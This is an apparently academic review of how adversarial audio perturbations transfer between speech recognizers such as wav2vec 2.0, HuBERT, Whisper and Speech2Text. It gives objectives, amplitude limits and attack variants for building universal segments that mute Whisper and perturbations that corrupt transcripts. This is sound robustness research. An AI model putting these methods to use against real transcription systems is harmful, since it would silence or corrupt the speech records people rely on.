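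To rule out the shared architecture as the explanation, Olivier, Abdullah and Raj compared wav2vec 2.0 networks with and without pretraining, and concluded that self-supervised pretraining is the main cause of the transfer. The networks without pretraining learn only from transcripts, but have the same convolution layers, Transformer and waveform input as the pretrained ones. Some of the comparisons are also between networks of equal size.

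The comparison is less able to separate the effect of the pretraining objective from that of the extra training that comes with it. A pretrained network has gone through many more updates, often on far more audio, before training on transcripts begins. wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT also have different objectives, since the first picks the right vector from a list and the second predicts a cluster. An effect that appears across these families therefore does not depend on one particular loss function, but it may still come from the amount of speech used in training, whatever the task. A stricter control would be a network trained on an equally large amount of transcribed speech. Whisper comes close to this, so transfer between Whisper models is also informative about wav2vec 2.0.

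Work on speech denoising also provides evidence against architecture as the cause. *Are Deep Speech Denoising Models Robust to Adversarial Noise?* (2025) reports attacks on Demucs, a network that removes noise from speech. Perturbations below the threshold of hearing did not transfer between three released Demucs checkpoints, despite similar training data. Perturbations computed on two of the checkpoints lowered the quality of the third's output, but the speech remained intelligible. The comparison with recognizers is loose because a denoiser outputs sound instead of text. Still, these results show that a shared architecture and similar training data are not always enough for transfer, even when the perturbation is computed on more than one model.

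### The feature explanation

Olivier, Abdullah and Raj attribute the effect to overlap between the features that different models use. A recognizer bases its output on many features of the sound, some so faint that a tiny perturbation can reverse them. To make a model output a whole sentence, an attacker has to set many of these features precisely. The sentence then transfers only if the target model uses the same features in much the same way.

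Supervised training gives little reason to expect such agreement, because a network can produce the right text from many different selections of features, and two training runs may learn different ones. Self-supervised training requires a broader set, since a network that fills in hidden speech needs features for almost anything the speech might contain. On this account, the features of two pretrained networks overlap more, so more of the features targeted by a perturbation fitted to one network are also present in the other.

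This account explains why a target sentence can transfer between models that share no weights. It also explains why the difference from supervised models is larger for targeted attacks than for untargeted ones, since causing a wrong word requires far less agreement between models than producing a complete sentence. It implies that both the source and the target need the pretraining. The table of seven recognizers supports this only weakly, because its results come from a different kind of attack.

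The results for the large wav2vec 2.0 model fit this explanation less well. If the base and large networks had learned much the same features, perturbations that scramble everything the base network computes should have hurt the large one, but at 30 dB its WER rose by only about half a point. Perturbations made to have the base model output a chosen sentence also failed to make the large model output it. Perhaps the large network has most of the base network's features along with many others, so it can do without the damaged ones, but that is a guess. Comparing the gradients of separately pretrained networks would test the overlap more directly. If these networks share features, the signs of their gradients should agree more often than those of networks trained only on transcripts.

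### From wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT to Whisper small

Whisper learned from transcripts from the start, so if the explanation is right, perturbations from self-supervised models should have little effect on it. Xie and colleagues tested this in 2026 while developing an untargeted attack on live speech. Because an attacker can't compute a perturbation for words that nobody has spoken yet, they used a generator, a network with about 7.3 million parameters. It takes the first one to four seconds of speech and a language model's prediction of the next words, and produces a perturbation for a three-second window.

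The researchers trained one generator on wav2vec 2.0 Large and another on HuBERT-Large. Both recognizers had been fine-tuned on the 960 hours of LibriSpeech. The perturbation had an SNR of 20 dB relative to the speech in its window, so its amplitude was 10% of the speech's, which is quite audible. The table gives the WER for the generator trained on wav2vec 2.0 when the attack begins immediately.

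| Speech heard before the attack | wav2vec 2.0 Large (source) | HuBERT-Large | Whisper small |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | about 2% | about 2% | about 4% |
| 1 second | 35.6% | 19.1% | 4.9% |
| 2 seconds | 32.7% | 19.0% | 4.5% |
| 3 seconds | 22.7% | 11.6% | 4.3% |
| 4 seconds | 20.6% | 9.1% | 4.1% |

The transfer ratio from wav2vec 2.0 to HuBERT is about 0.4 to 0.55 in these rows. From HuBERT to wav2vec 2.0, it is similar at three of the four lengths but falls to 0.08 at two seconds. White noise at the same level changed wav2vec 2.0's WER by at most 0.2 points, and HuBERT is of comparable size and accuracy, so noise is unlikely to explain the rise in HuBERT's WER. A universal perturbation computed on wav2vec 2.0, averaged over all the timings, also raised HuBERT's error by more than half as much as it raised wav2vec 2.0's, so the transfer doesn't depend on the generator or on the language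 model's predictions.

The attacks barely transferred to Whisper small. Xie and colleagues tested the generators trained on each of the two source models, a variant that received the source model's own transcript of the attacked window instead of a guess, and the universal perturbation. Across 12 timing combinations, the WER under these four methods was 4.1% to 5.3%, compared with 3.9% to 4.2% on clean audio, and the average rise was 0.3 to 0.5 points. The transfer ratio for the one-second row in the table is about 0.03. The median error rate within the three-second window was zero in every test, so dilution by the untouched part of the recording doesn't explain the weak transfer.

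The four methods aren't fully independent, since three use the same kind of generator and all four perturb three seconds of audio at the same level. None is especially strong even on its own source model, where the universal perturbation never raised the WER above 19%. The result shows convincingly that these perturbations don't transfer to Whisper small, but it doesn't establish how well a stronger one would transfer.

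### Whisper's decoder as an explanation

Xie and colleagues attribute the failure to Whisper's architecture, especially its decoder. The decoder uses the earlier text to predict each token, so it can override a damaged stretch of sound with a word that fits the context. They also mention Whisper's spectrogram input, its different vocabulary, and the clean speech on both sides of the window, which its encoder can use.

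Perturbations made for Whisper still make it fail despite this kind of decoder. Olivier and Raj achieved this at 35 to 45 dB, with less than a fifth of the perturbation amplitude that Xie and colleagues allowed. In *Beyond Waveform Robustness*, Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) raised the WER of Whisper small from 4.8% to 61.1% with projected gradient descent, and to 77.7% with a version that keeps part of the direction of earlier steps.

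This doesn't refute the explanation outright. An attacker with Whisper's gradients computes the perturbation through the decoder and can look for changes that the decoder will not correct. A perturbation computed on wav2vec 2.0 is not optimized against Whisper's decoder, so the decoder might well correct its effects.

Two other results make it doubtful that the decoder is the main reason. In the table of seven recognizers, Olivier and Raj tested supervised encoders with and without a decoder, using perturbations from wav2vec 2.0. At 20 dB, the recurrent model's error rose by 17 points without a decoder and 18 with one. The Transformer's error rose by 7 points without a decoder and 4 with one. A decoder may have helped the Transformer a little, but the models without one resisted nearly as well.

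Transfer from Whisper to other recognizers is more informative, because models with CTC decoding have no separate decoder that could override the perturbation. Liao and colleagues computed perturbations on Whisper small and tested them on HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0 recognizers of this kind. Most attacks that add noise to the waveform again transferred poorly, and the WER often stayed close to its clean value. Liao and colleagues' own method, which resynthesizes the speech, did better. If perturbations fail in both directions, it seems more likely that the models have different weaknesses than that one of them is unusually robust. However, part of the failure in this direction may occur because attacks on Whisper work partly by misleading its decoder, which has no effect on a CTC model.

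### Waveform and spectrogram inputs

Whisper takes a log-Mel spectrogram as input, while wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT take the raw waveform. Tian, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Transferability of Audio Adversarial Example for Both Frequency- and Time-domain*, studied this difference in classifiers of environmental sounds such as those in UrbanSound8k. Perturbations computed on a waveform classifier fooled waveform models in 96.0% of cases and spectrogram models in 19.0%. Perturbations computed on a spectrogram classifier fooled spectrogram models in 88.6% of cases and waveform models in 23.7%.

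These figures exaggerate the effect of the input. The high ones appear to come from the source models themselves, so the comparison is between a white-box attack and a transferred one. A fairer comparison is with other models that take the same input as the source models. In a related test by Tian and colleagues, perturbations computed jointly on a waveform model and a spectrogram model fooled four other ordinary waveform models in 35% to 62% of cases. The 19% is below that range, which suggests that the input still matters, but the gap is far smaller. Classifiers also choose one label per recording, so these percentages are weak evidence about speech recognizers.

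There is a simple reason why the input could matter. Write $S(x)$ for the spectrogram of a recording $x$ and $J$ for the matrix that describes how each entry of $S$ changes with each audio sample. By the chain rule, the gradient that Whisper's loss has in the waveform is

$$\nabla_x L = J^{\top}\,\nabla_S L.$$

The original Whisper models compute 80 spectrogram values for every 160 new audio samples. The matrix $J$ therefore has half as many rows as columns, so at least half of the independent directions in which the waveform can change have no first-order effect on Whisper's input. A waveform model has no such fixed filter at its input and may be sensitive to these changes.

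If a perturbation from wav2vec 2.0 were spread evenly over all directions, removing half of them would still leave about 71% of its amplitude. That loss is modest compared with the drop in transfer ratio from about 0.5 on HuBERT to 0.03 on Whisper small, so the filter would explain only part of the drop. Either the directions in which wav2vec 2.0 is vulnerable lie mostly in the part that the spectrogram discards, or what remains of the perturbation lies in directions to which Whisper's own network is insensitive. Taking the same kind of input also does not guarantee transfer, since the large wav2vec 2.0 withstood perturbations from the base network.

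Perturbations can also transfer from CTC models to Whisper. Jin and colleagues computed targeted perturbations on DeepSpeech 2, a CTC model, and tested them on Whisper large-v3. The Carlini-Wagner attack gave a WER of 51%. Adding a term that pulls the perturbed audio's representation in WavLM, a self-supervised model, towards that of a recording of the target sentence raised the WER to 77%. The SNR was 8.8 dB in both cases, so a difference in loudness cannot explain the extra 26 points. But at that level the perturbation has 36% of the speech's amplitude, and an automatic metric rated the audio quality at 1.7 out of 5. Some of the errors may come from an audible trace of that recording rather than a weakness that the models share. Early layers of WavLM worked better than late ones, which would be consistent with a perturbation that imitates the sound of speech.

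Distinguishing the explanations would require changing one factor at a time. A CTC recognizer with a spectrogram input would isolate the effect of the decoder, and a wav2vec 2.0 encoder with a Whisper-like decoder would isolate the effect of the input. Xie and colleagues changed both at once. They also changed the pretraining, since Whisper small had no self-supervised pretraining. The feature explanation would therefore predict their result even if the decoder and the spectrogram made no difference.

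### How far pretraining raised transfer

Shared self-supervised pretraining raised the transfer of targeted attacks above the older baseline. Models without common weights transcribed adversarial audio as the attacker's chosen sentences at 30 dB, whereas earlier gradient attacks had failed to transfer even between copies of a model that differed only in the random seed. A comparison with unpretrained wav2vec 2.0 networks makes it unlikely that the newer architecture alone was responsible. It is less certain whether the pretraining objective or the amount of pretraining matters more.

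The evidence that self-supervised pretraining increases transfer is weaker for untargeted attacks. The transfer ratio is about 0.5 between wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT and only 0.1 from DeepSpeech 2 to Espresso, but the two experiments used different attacks at different perturbation levels, and wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT also share waveform input and CTC decoding. Olivier and Raj tested both pretrained and supervised pairs under the same conditions, at 25 dB. Error rose by 43 and 34 points for the pretrained pairs with separate weights, only somewhat more than the 30-point rise that was the highest among supervised pairs without a common encoder.

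## Universal segments moved between Whisper sizes

Raina and colleagues tested whether muting segments computed on one size of Whisper (tiny, base, small or medium) also work on the others. Each segment silenced its source model almost completely but had no measurable effect on other sizes. The four models have no weights in common, but OpenAI trained them on the same recordings with the same objective. The result suggests that this shared training is not enough to make a perturbation computed on one size work often on another.

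### How an attacker computes a muting segment

Write $\tilde{x}$ for the segment, $x^{(j)}$ for the $j$-th of $J$ training recordings, $\oplus$ for playing one sound after another, and $y_0$ for the tokens that give the decoder its instructions. The attacker looks for the segment that makes the end token as likely as possible in first position on all the recordings at once:

$$\hat{x} = \arg\max_{\lVert\tilde{x}\rVert_\infty \le 0.02}\; \prod_{j=1}^{J} P(y_1 = \text{end} \mid \tilde{x}\oplus x^{(j)},\, y_0).$$

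Multiplying the probabilities across recordings makes the segment universal, because a very low probability on one recording makes the whole product small. A segment that works only before certain words therefore scores badly. The limit of 0.02 on each sample keeps the segment quieter than typical speech, and it probably sounds like static. The attacker adjusts only the 0.64-second segment and leaves Whisper's weights fixed.

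Raina and colleagues computed segments on 2,864 LibriSpeech recordings and tested them on 2,939 others. They did this for eight models, the multilingual and English-only versions of tiny, base, small and medium (the English-only names end in ".en"). Computing a segment on one graphics processor took about half an hour for tiny and more than eight hours for medium. For base.en, they had to start from three different random segments before they found one that was strong enough.

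Each segment muted between 97.8% (medium) and 99.7% (tiny.en) of recordings on its own source model, and the average transcript shrank from about 18 words to less than 0.6 words. Most of the recordings that were not fully muted were long. The segments still shortened the transcripts of these failures, from 75 words to 11 on tiny and from 43 to 25 on medium.

Raina and colleagues calculated how strongly the probability of the first token depends on each part of the audio, using the length of the gradient, which is large if small changes to the sound would change the probability a lot. When muting succeeded on the tiny model, this value averaged 835 for the segment and only 5 for the speech. When muting failed, it was 101 for the segment and 192 for the speech. A successful segment therefore affects the first token far more than the speech does. The high values also suggest that success depends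 on the exact waveform, which is a bad sign for transfer because details that matter this much to one model may not affect another.

### Tests on other sizes

For the transfer test, Raina and colleagues played tiny's segment before speech for base, small and medium, and medium's segment for the other three sizes. The transferred segments had no more effect than random ones. The muting rate was 0.0% in all six tests, which means that at most one of the 2,939 recordings was muted in each. The transcripts averaged 17.3 to 17.9 words, matching each target model's average without an attack to a tenth of a word.

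These six results cover many recordings but appear to depend on only two segments, one from tiny and one from medium. The four sizes form twelve pairs of source and target, but the test never used base or small as the source. It also left out the large model and pairs with the same dimensions, such as tiny and tiny.en. Testing those pairs would have shown whether matching dimensions help.

Wong and Shen (2025), in *Whisper Smarter, not Harder*, added small.en as a source. They computed segments on tiny.en and small.en from recordings of TED talks and limited the amplitude to 0.005, a quarter of the earlier value. The segments muted 80.4% of recordings on tiny.en and 94.8% on small.en when used on the model they were computed on, but none when used on the other model. After the swap, transcripts still averaged about 123 words, and the WER was 33% and 35%, compared with 34% and 36% without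 an attack.

The same researchers also tried a less demanding goal, which they call partial suppression. The attacker now raises the probability of the end token at each of the first few positions instead of only the first:

$$\max_{\tilde{x}}\; \sum_{i} \frac{1}{T_i}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i} \log P\bigl(y_t^{(i)} = \text{end} \mid \tilde{x}\oplus x^{(i)},\, y_{<t}^{(i)}\bigr),$$

where $T_i$ is the number of positions that count for recording $i$. A target model that resists muting could then still stop after three or four words. On tiny.en, this segment left an average of 2.3 words. On small.en it left 69, because the training had not converged. Neither segment shortened the other model's transcripts. Wong and Shen ran most of their experiments only once, and their segments were quiet, so their zeros are weaker evidence than the earlier ones. They do come from other recordings and another research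 group, though.

A muting rate of 0% could hide near misses, where the end token is the second most likely token. The transcript lengths make this unlikely. On the source model, even a segment that failed to mute a recording deleted much of the transcript, while on another size it deleted nothing. Measuring the probability that the target model assigns to the end token would be a more direct check.

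### The same model with new speech or a new task

Raina and colleagues also describe their segments as transferring to new datasets and tasks. Those tests change only the speech or the instructions, not the model, so they don't show whether two models share a weakness. On all eight models, the segments computed on audiobooks muted at least 92% of recordings of TED talks, BBC broadcasts and volunteers reading sentences.

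Changing the task had more effect. The researchers took the segments computed for English transcription and played them before speech in four other languages, which Whisper was set to translate into English. The table gives the share of recordings that each segment muted on its source model.

| Model | French | German | Russian | Korean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tiny | 99.9% | 94.6% | 96.8% | 94.2% |
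| base | 73.1% | 70.0% | 34.1% | 7.9% |
| small | 53.4% | 59.1% | 39.2% | 65.7% |
| medium | 10.5% | 50.7% | 21.7% | 15.5% |

The test changes both the spoken language and the decoder's instructions, so it is unclear which of them weakens the attack. On Whisper medium, the average muting rate across the four languages is 25%, even though the weights are the same. If new speech and two different instruction tokens can remove most of the effect, it is less surprising that changing all the weights removes it entirely.

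The results for tiny complicate this argument. Its segment remained almost fully effective when the language and task changed, averaging 96%, but had no effect on the three larger sizes. A segment can therefore be very robust on its own model without being more likely to transfer. By contrast, Chen and colleagues argued that in older attacks on DeepSpeech, robust perturbations were the ones that transferred. Their perturbations were also loud and lasted as long as speech, whereas a muting segment is quiet and ends before the speech begins.

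### The end token's position among the embeddings

Raina and colleagues explain the lack of transfer by the fact that the end token has no sound. Their argument starts with the last step of the decoder, which produces a vector $q$ and compares it with a stored vector $w_j$, called an embedding, for each token $j$ in the vocabulary. The model writes the token with the highest score:

$$\hat{j} = \arg\max_j\; w_j^{\top} q.$$

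A recording of the word "zoo" should therefore produce a $q$ close to the embedding of "zoo". Tokens with similar embeddings should also sound alike, and to some extent they do. In all four multilingual sizes, the tokens closest to "zoo" include "Z", "j" and "ch".

Embeddings from different sizes can't be compared directly, since they differ in width. Raina and colleagues instead describe each token by its position relative to other tokens. They take the set $D$ of tokens that have a sound, which in practice means those that begin with an English letter or a digit. For any token $r$ in model $\theta$, they list its cosine similarity to every token in $D$. They then measure how far this list changes between two models:

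$$\rho_i(r;\theta) = \cos(w_i, w_r)\ \text{ for } i \in D, \qquad s(r;\theta_m,\theta_n) = \lVert \rho(r;\theta_m) - \rho(r;\theta_n)\rVert_2.$$

A small $s$ means that the token has kept its position. Ordinary words should have a small $s$, because a word like "zoo" corresponds to the same sound in every model. The closest neighbours of the end token seem arbitrary and differ between model sizes. They include "Male" and "Pro" in tiny, "Jared" in base, and "Everyone" and "sound" in medium. The researchers conclude that this token has no real sound and that each segment exploits a peculiarity of one model.

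They turn this idea into a criterion. A segment that mutes both models should exist if the end token moves no further than ordinary tokens usually do, with an allowance of two standard deviations:

$$s(\text{end};\theta_m,\theta_n) \;\le\; \tau = \text{mean}_{r\in D}\, s(r;\theta_m,\theta_n) + 2\,\text{sd}_{r\in D}\, s(r;\theta_m,\theta_n).$$

For tiny and small, ordinary tokens shift by 5.46 on average with a standard deviation of 1.22, so the threshold is $5.46 + 2 \times 1.22 = 7.90$. The end token shifts by 4.57, which is below both the threshold and the average for ordinary tokens. The next table repeats this calculation for all the multilingual pairs, using the published means and standard deviations.

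| Pair | Shift of end token | Threshold | Meets criterion | Muting rate on the other model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tiny and base | 6.54 | 1.94 | no | 0% (from tiny) |
| tiny and small | 4.57 | 7.90 | yes | 0% (from tiny) |
| tiny and medium | 4.21 | 10.24 | yes | 0% (both directions) |
| base and small | 9.67 | 7.89 | no | not tested |
| base and medium | 9.41 | 11.51 | yes | 0% (from medium) |
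| small and medium | 3.52 | 6.17 | yes | 0% (from medium) |

Five of the six transfer tests were between models that meet the criterion, and all five failed. The criterion therefore cannot explain these failures, though they don't strictly refute it, because it predicts only that a common segment exists. Among the English-only models, the end token exceeds the threshold in five of six pairs, which looks more like what Raina and colleagues describe.

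One weakness of the criterion is that it considers only the last step of the model. A muting segment passes through the encoder and every layer of the decoder before it affects $q$. Two models with the same arrangement of embeddings could still need entirely different sounds to produce the same $q$. Also, $q$ only has to give the end token a higher score than any other token. It can do this without being close to the end token's embedding, which leaves many possible vectors and probably many possible segments.

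The basic idea may be right even if the criterion is not. Training on transcripts forces every size to connect the word "zoo" with the same sounds. It does little to make the models connect the same sound with ending a transcript before the first word, because they are not supposed to learn from speech recordings with empty transcripts. Each model's response to such a sound would then be an accident of its own training. If so, a universal segment that makes one size write an ordinary word should transfer to other sizes more often than a muting segment does. Comparing how often the two kinds of segment transfer would test the explanation without relying on embeddings.

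### Segments trained on several sizes

A single segment may mute two models even if an attacker who trains on only one of them won't find it. Suppose a segment has only four samples, each between −1 and 1. Model A ends its transcript if $x_1+x_2+x_3+x_4 \ge 2$, and model B does so if $x_1+x_2-x_3-x_4 \ge 2$. An attacker who trains on A alone will raise all four samples to 1, which gives a score of 4 on A but 0 on B. The segment $(1,1,0,0)$ scores 2 on both models and so mutes both. More training on A won't lead the attacker to this segment, because raising the last two samples increases the score on A.

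A common segment is possible here only because each model needs less than the maximum push. If samples were limited to half the amplitude, the attacker could still mute either model alone, but not both with one segment. Real Whisper models also seem to need less than the maximum, since Wong and Shen muted most recordings on tiny.en and small.en with a quarter of the amplitude that Raina and colleagues allowed. The comparison is loose because a neural network doesn't respond in proportion to its input.

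Raina and colleagues looked for common segments by training on several English-only models at once. They started from either a random segment or one that already muted one of the models. The table shows the best of three attempts for each setting.

| Models used in training | Starting segment | tiny.en | base.en | small.en | medium.en |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| tiny.en | random | 99.7% | 0% | | |
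| tiny.en, base.en | random | 99.4% | 0% | | |
| tiny.en, base.en | from base.en | 0% | 98.8% | | |
| tiny.en, base.en, small.en | random | 98.4% | 99.1% | 0% | |
| tiny.en, base.en, small.en | from small.en | 0% | 0% | 99.2% | |
| all four | random | 95.1% | 0% | 0% | 98.3% |

Training on three models produced a segment that mutes both tiny.en and base.en, although three attempts at training on just these two had failed to find one. The likely reason is longer training. The researchers trained each combination for as long as its most demanding member needs on its own, which is 40 passes over the data for tiny.en and base.en but 120 once small.en is included. They had observed that longer training only strengthens a segment. The failures in the other rows may thus be due more to the search than to the models, and they don't prove that no segment can mute small.en together with another size.

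The starting segment also matters. When training began with a segment that already muted base.en or small.en, the result muted only that model. Training apparently stays near a solution for one model instead of moving towards a shared one. Every muting rate in the table is either 0% or at least 95%, so there is little sign of a gradual trade-off between models.

These results also contradict the embedding criterion more directly than the failed transfer tests do. Raina and colleagues argue that a common segment would require the end token to have similar positions in both models, but they found common segments for two pairs that exceed the threshold. The end token shifts by 12.13 between tiny.en and base.en, against a threshold of 6.30, and by 9.14 between tiny.en and medium.en, against a threshold of 5.94. The only English-only pair that meets the criterion is base.en and medium.en, with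 a shift of 6.65 against a threshold of 7.16, yet training on all four models muted medium.en and left base.en unaffected.

An attacker gains little from joint training unless the target is among the models used in it. Muting two known models with one segment isn't transfer, since the attacker used the gradients of both. The segment trained on tiny.en alone had no effect on base.en. The table includes no test of a jointly trained segment on a model left out of its training, and success there seems unlikely, since jointly trained segments often failed to mute even the models they were trained on.

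### Universal perturbations with other aims

Universal segments can also be used for purposes other than muting. In *Controlling Whisper*, Raina and Gales (2024) computed segments that make Whisper translate speech into English when it is set to transcribe. They took Whisper's own translations of the training recordings as targets and looked for a segment that makes those translations likely in transcription mode. They used only Whisper medium because the smaller sizes translate too poorly, so the study provides no evidence on transfer between sizes.

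All-or-nothing behaviour isn't limited to the end token. When a segment with the same length and amplitude limit as a muting segment was applied to French speech, the output was English in about 43% of cases. Ten times the amplitude raised this to 62%, and a much stronger segment of 5.12 seconds reached 98%. In each setting, almost every output was either entirely English or entirely French. Universal segments of this type may therefore seem to have no effect on a target model until they are strong enough to switch its output.

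Raina and Gales also found a side effect of the segment for Russian speech. With it, 167 translations began with "however, it is clear that", compared with one without the attack. Medium seems to have processed the segment itself as speech. If other sizes also produced these words when given the segment, that would support the view that sounds that models interpret as words transfer and muting sounds do not.

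Some universal perturbations do transfer to Whisper, even from unrelated models. *Whispering Under the Eaves* describes AudioShield, a system meant to protect phone calls from automatic transcription. It passes speech through an autoencoder, a network that compresses a recording into a code and rebuilds it from that code. AudioShield adds the same perturbation to the code of every recording. Its developers computed the perturbation on DeepSpeech 2 with the target phrase "open the door" and tested it on 2,000 short recordings with Whisper large-v3. They counted a success when at least half of the characters were wrong, whether or not Whisper output the target phrase. AudioShield succeeded on 85.4% of recordings, with a WER of 96.8%. Three older universal perturbations, which add noise directly to the waveform, succeeded on 24% to 66%.

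Some of this damage may be ordinary distortion. The developers give no error rate for large-v3 on the clean recordings or on speech that has only passed through the autoencoder. The autoencoder alone seems to do little harm, since its output scored 3.84 out of 5 on an automatic measure of audio quality, compared with 3.99 for clean speech. With the perturbation, the score fell to 2.45. But audio quality isn't the same as transcript accuracy, and a better control would be random changes to the code that lower the quality as much.

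AudioShield also moves its perturbation closer to the code of a synthetic voice speaking the target phrase. Part of the effect may therefore come from speech-like sound that any recognizer would respond to, as with the loud perturbations that Jin and colleagues transferred from DeepSpeech 2 to the same Whisper model.

Even so, AudioShield's universal perturbation, computed on an unrelated recognizer, ruined most transcripts on large-v3, while a universal muting segment from another Whisper size changed the average transcript length by less than a tenth of a word. Universality therefore does not in itself prevent transfer. AudioShield alters the whole recording and succeeds with almost any error, whereas a muting segment leaves the speech unaltered and has to produce one particular token. A more informative test of whether Whisper sizes share weaknesses would be to compute a perturbation on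 one size, spread it over the entire recording and count any mistake that another size makes.

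## Input-specific perturbations between Whisper sizes

In 2022 Olivier and Raj attacked each of the nine original Whisper models directly, computing a separate perturbation for each recording at an SNR of 35 to 45 dB. Larger size protected the models much better against noise than against these attacks. Olivier and Raj did not report any tests of transfer between sizes.

*Speech Robust Bench* (2024), a comparison of many recognizers, also found that resistance to noise is a poor predictor of resistance to attack. Whisper was among the most robust models against ordinary disturbances, but wav2vec 2.0 models better resisted perturbations computed for a single recording. Larger Whisper models weren't safer against universal perturbations either. Whisper base and small were among the most robust recognizers in that test, and perturbations carried over less well from one recording to another on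 the smaller Whisper models than on the larger ones.

### Between tiny and base

In *Transferable Adversarial Attacks against ASR*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2024) computed untargeted perturbations on Whisper tiny and tested them on base, and vice versa. They used the first 500 recordings in LibriSpeech's clean test set. Each attack ran for 50 steps and could change each audio sample by at most 0.0035 or 0.002, which gave average SNRs of 30 and 35 dB. They tried projected gradient descent and three variants of it, which add momentum, variance tuning or a speech mask. The last column gives the WER when they ran projected gradient descent directly on the target.

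| Source and target | SNR | Clean | White noise | Projected gradient descent | Momentum | Variance tuning | Speech mask | Direct attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| tiny to base | 30 dB | 4.5% | 4.5% | 43.8% | 56.0% | 47.3% | 48.1% | 82.7% |
| tiny to base | 35 dB | 4.5% | 4.5% | 31.8% | 34.9% | 33.7% | 34.4% | 71.9% |
| base to tiny | 30 dB | 6.0% | 6.1% | 53.5% | 53.8% | 51.1% | 51.2% | 92.3% |
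| base to tiny | 35 dB | 6.0% | 6.1% | 37.5% | 38.1% | 39.6% | 41.7% | 95.3% |

These perturbations transfer, and loudness doesn't explain this, since white noise, babble, music and natural sounds at the same levels changed either model's WER by at most 0.3 points. With projected gradient descent at 30 dB, the perturbation from tiny raised base's WER by 39 points, half the 78-point increase from a direct attack. Across all four attacks and both levels, transferred perturbations raised WER by 35% to 65% as much as the same attack did directly. The transfer ratio, which compares the effect on the target with the effect on the source, ranged from 0.31 to 0.61.

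Raina and colleagues, by contrast, had no success transferring muting segments between model sizes. Tiny and base share no weights in either experiment, so the type of attack must account for much of the difference.

The share of the direct damage that transferred also rose with amplitude, and was higher at 30 dB than at 35 dB in all eight comparisons. This is probably because a direct attack has already ruined most transcripts at 35 dB and gains little from extra amplitude, while the transferred perturbation can still do more damage. Transfer would probably be even weaker at 40 dB, where Olivier and Raj's direct attacks still worked.

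Some of the published figures look like copying errors. The direct attacks with momentum and with the speech mask have the same WERs on base, 83.89% at one level and 70.98% at the other. Gao and colleagues also ran the tests on 500 recordings from LJ Speech, a corpus of one woman reading aloud, and got similar results at 30 dB, with WERs of 42% to 49% on base and 50% to 53% on tiny. But those results contain more repeated figures, including a WER of 26.75% in both directions at 35 dB, so they add only limited support.

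### Speech2Text as a control

Gao and colleagues included three sizes of Speech2Text, another encoder-decoder Transformer. Like Whisper, it takes a spectrogram with 80 frequency bands as input. Testing attacks between Whisper and Speech2Text therefore shows how well they transfer between models that have similar inputs and decoders but belong to different families. The table gives the rise in the target's WER, in percentage points, under projected gradient descent at 30 dB.

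| Source | Whisper tiny | Whisper base | Speech2Text small | Speech2Text medium | Speech2Text large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper tiny | (direct) | 39.3 | 17.3 | 12.5 | 10.5 |
| Whisper base | 47.5 | (direct) | 17.1 | 14.1 | 12.7 |
| Speech2Text small | 6.6 | 4.4 | (direct) | 23.4 | 14.1 |
| Speech2Text medium | 7.1 | 5.2 | 35.8 | (direct) | 20.9 |
| Speech2Text large | 12.2 | 9.8 | 45.9 | 43.3 | (direct) |

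For each of the five targets, every source from its own family does more damage than any source from the other family. Models of different sizes in a family don't share weights, but they share something else that makes transfer easier. Differences in the targets' robustness can't explain the result, because the comparison holds for each target separately.

Perturbations can transfer poorly to Whisper even from a model that also has a decoder and takes spectrogram input. Speech2Text has both features, yet the table shows that its perturbations raised the error of Whisper base by only 4 to 10 points. Xie and colleagues had attributed the failure of wav2vec 2.0 perturbations on Whisper small to Whisper's decoder and spectrogram input. A different kind of input or decoder may still make transfer harder.

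The common factor within a family is harder to identify. The Whisper sizes share their training data, objective, vocabulary (within the multilingual versions) and design, scaled up or down, and no experiment here varies these one at a time. The results also give little reason to think that Whisper's unusually large training set is responsible, because Speech2Text large damaged Speech2Text small almost as much as Whisper base damaged Whisper tiny (45.9 points against 47.5).

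Transfer between these two Whisper sizes is nonetheless high compared with older recognizers. Olivier and Raj's supervised pairs without a common encoder rose by 9 and 30 points at 25 dB, where the perturbation is nearly twice as strong as at 30 dB. Those pairs had the same training data but different architectures, which again suggests that sharing data is not enough for high transfer.

### Changes to the attack

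The three variants that Gao and colleagues tried all aim to stop a perturbation from fitting its source too closely. Momentum adds a running total $G$ of earlier gradients to the current one:

$$\delta_{k+1} = \mathrm{clip}_{[-\epsilon,\,\epsilon]}\bigl(\delta_k + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_\delta L(f(x+\delta_k),y) + G_k)\bigr).$$

If the gradient for an audio sample keeps the same sign from step to step, the total grows and determines the direction of the update, while gradients that keep changing sign cancel out. These sign changes may come from fine detail in the source model's loss that another model's loss wouldn't have.

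Variance tuning also computes gradients for slightly altered versions of the recording and uses them to correct the current gradient. This gives less weight to directions that raise the loss only for one exact version of the recording.

The speech mask $M$ is 1 where the recording contains speech and 0 elsewhere. The attacker multiplies the gradient by the mask at each sample, giving $M \odot \nabla_\delta L$, so the silent parts stay unchanged. Every recognizer has to use the speech, but models may differ in how they respond to faint sounds in silence. Gao and colleagues' mask excludes only the silence at the beginning and end of the recording.

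Compared with plain projected gradient descent, the three variants had little effect on transfer between tiny and base. They changed the transferred WER by between −2.3 and +12.3 points, and by less than 5 points in eleven of twelve cases. The mask had a larger effect on transfer between model families. On LibriSpeech at 30 dB, the WER of Whisper tiny under perturbations from Speech2Text large was 18.1% without the mask and 36.1% with it. On LJ Speech, the mask raised the WER only from 15.0% to 20.7%, so the benefit seems to depend on the recordings, perhaps on how much silence surrounds the speech.

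In *Time Shuffle*, Deng, Ye and colleagues (2026) compared a wider range of such changes, though not on Whisper. They cut each phoneme (a basic speech sound) into three pieces and shuffled the pieces, keeping the phonemes themselves in order. They report that people can't understand the result, but a wav2vec recognizer still transcribed it with a WER of 20%. They conclude that recognizers rely mainly on very short stretches of sound.

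Their attack adds gradients from several shuffled copies to the ordinary gradient:

$$g = \nabla_\delta L(f(x+\delta),y) + w\sum_{m=1}^{M}\nabla_\delta L(f(\tau_m(x+\delta)),y),$$

where $\tau_m$ is the $m$-th random shuffle. They used three copies, each with a weight $w$ of one third. Part of the gradient depends on the exact order of the sound and changes with every shuffle, so it partly cancels in the sum. The part that depends on short pieces remains. This helps transfer only if what changes under shuffling is also what other models lack, which is plausible but has to be tested.

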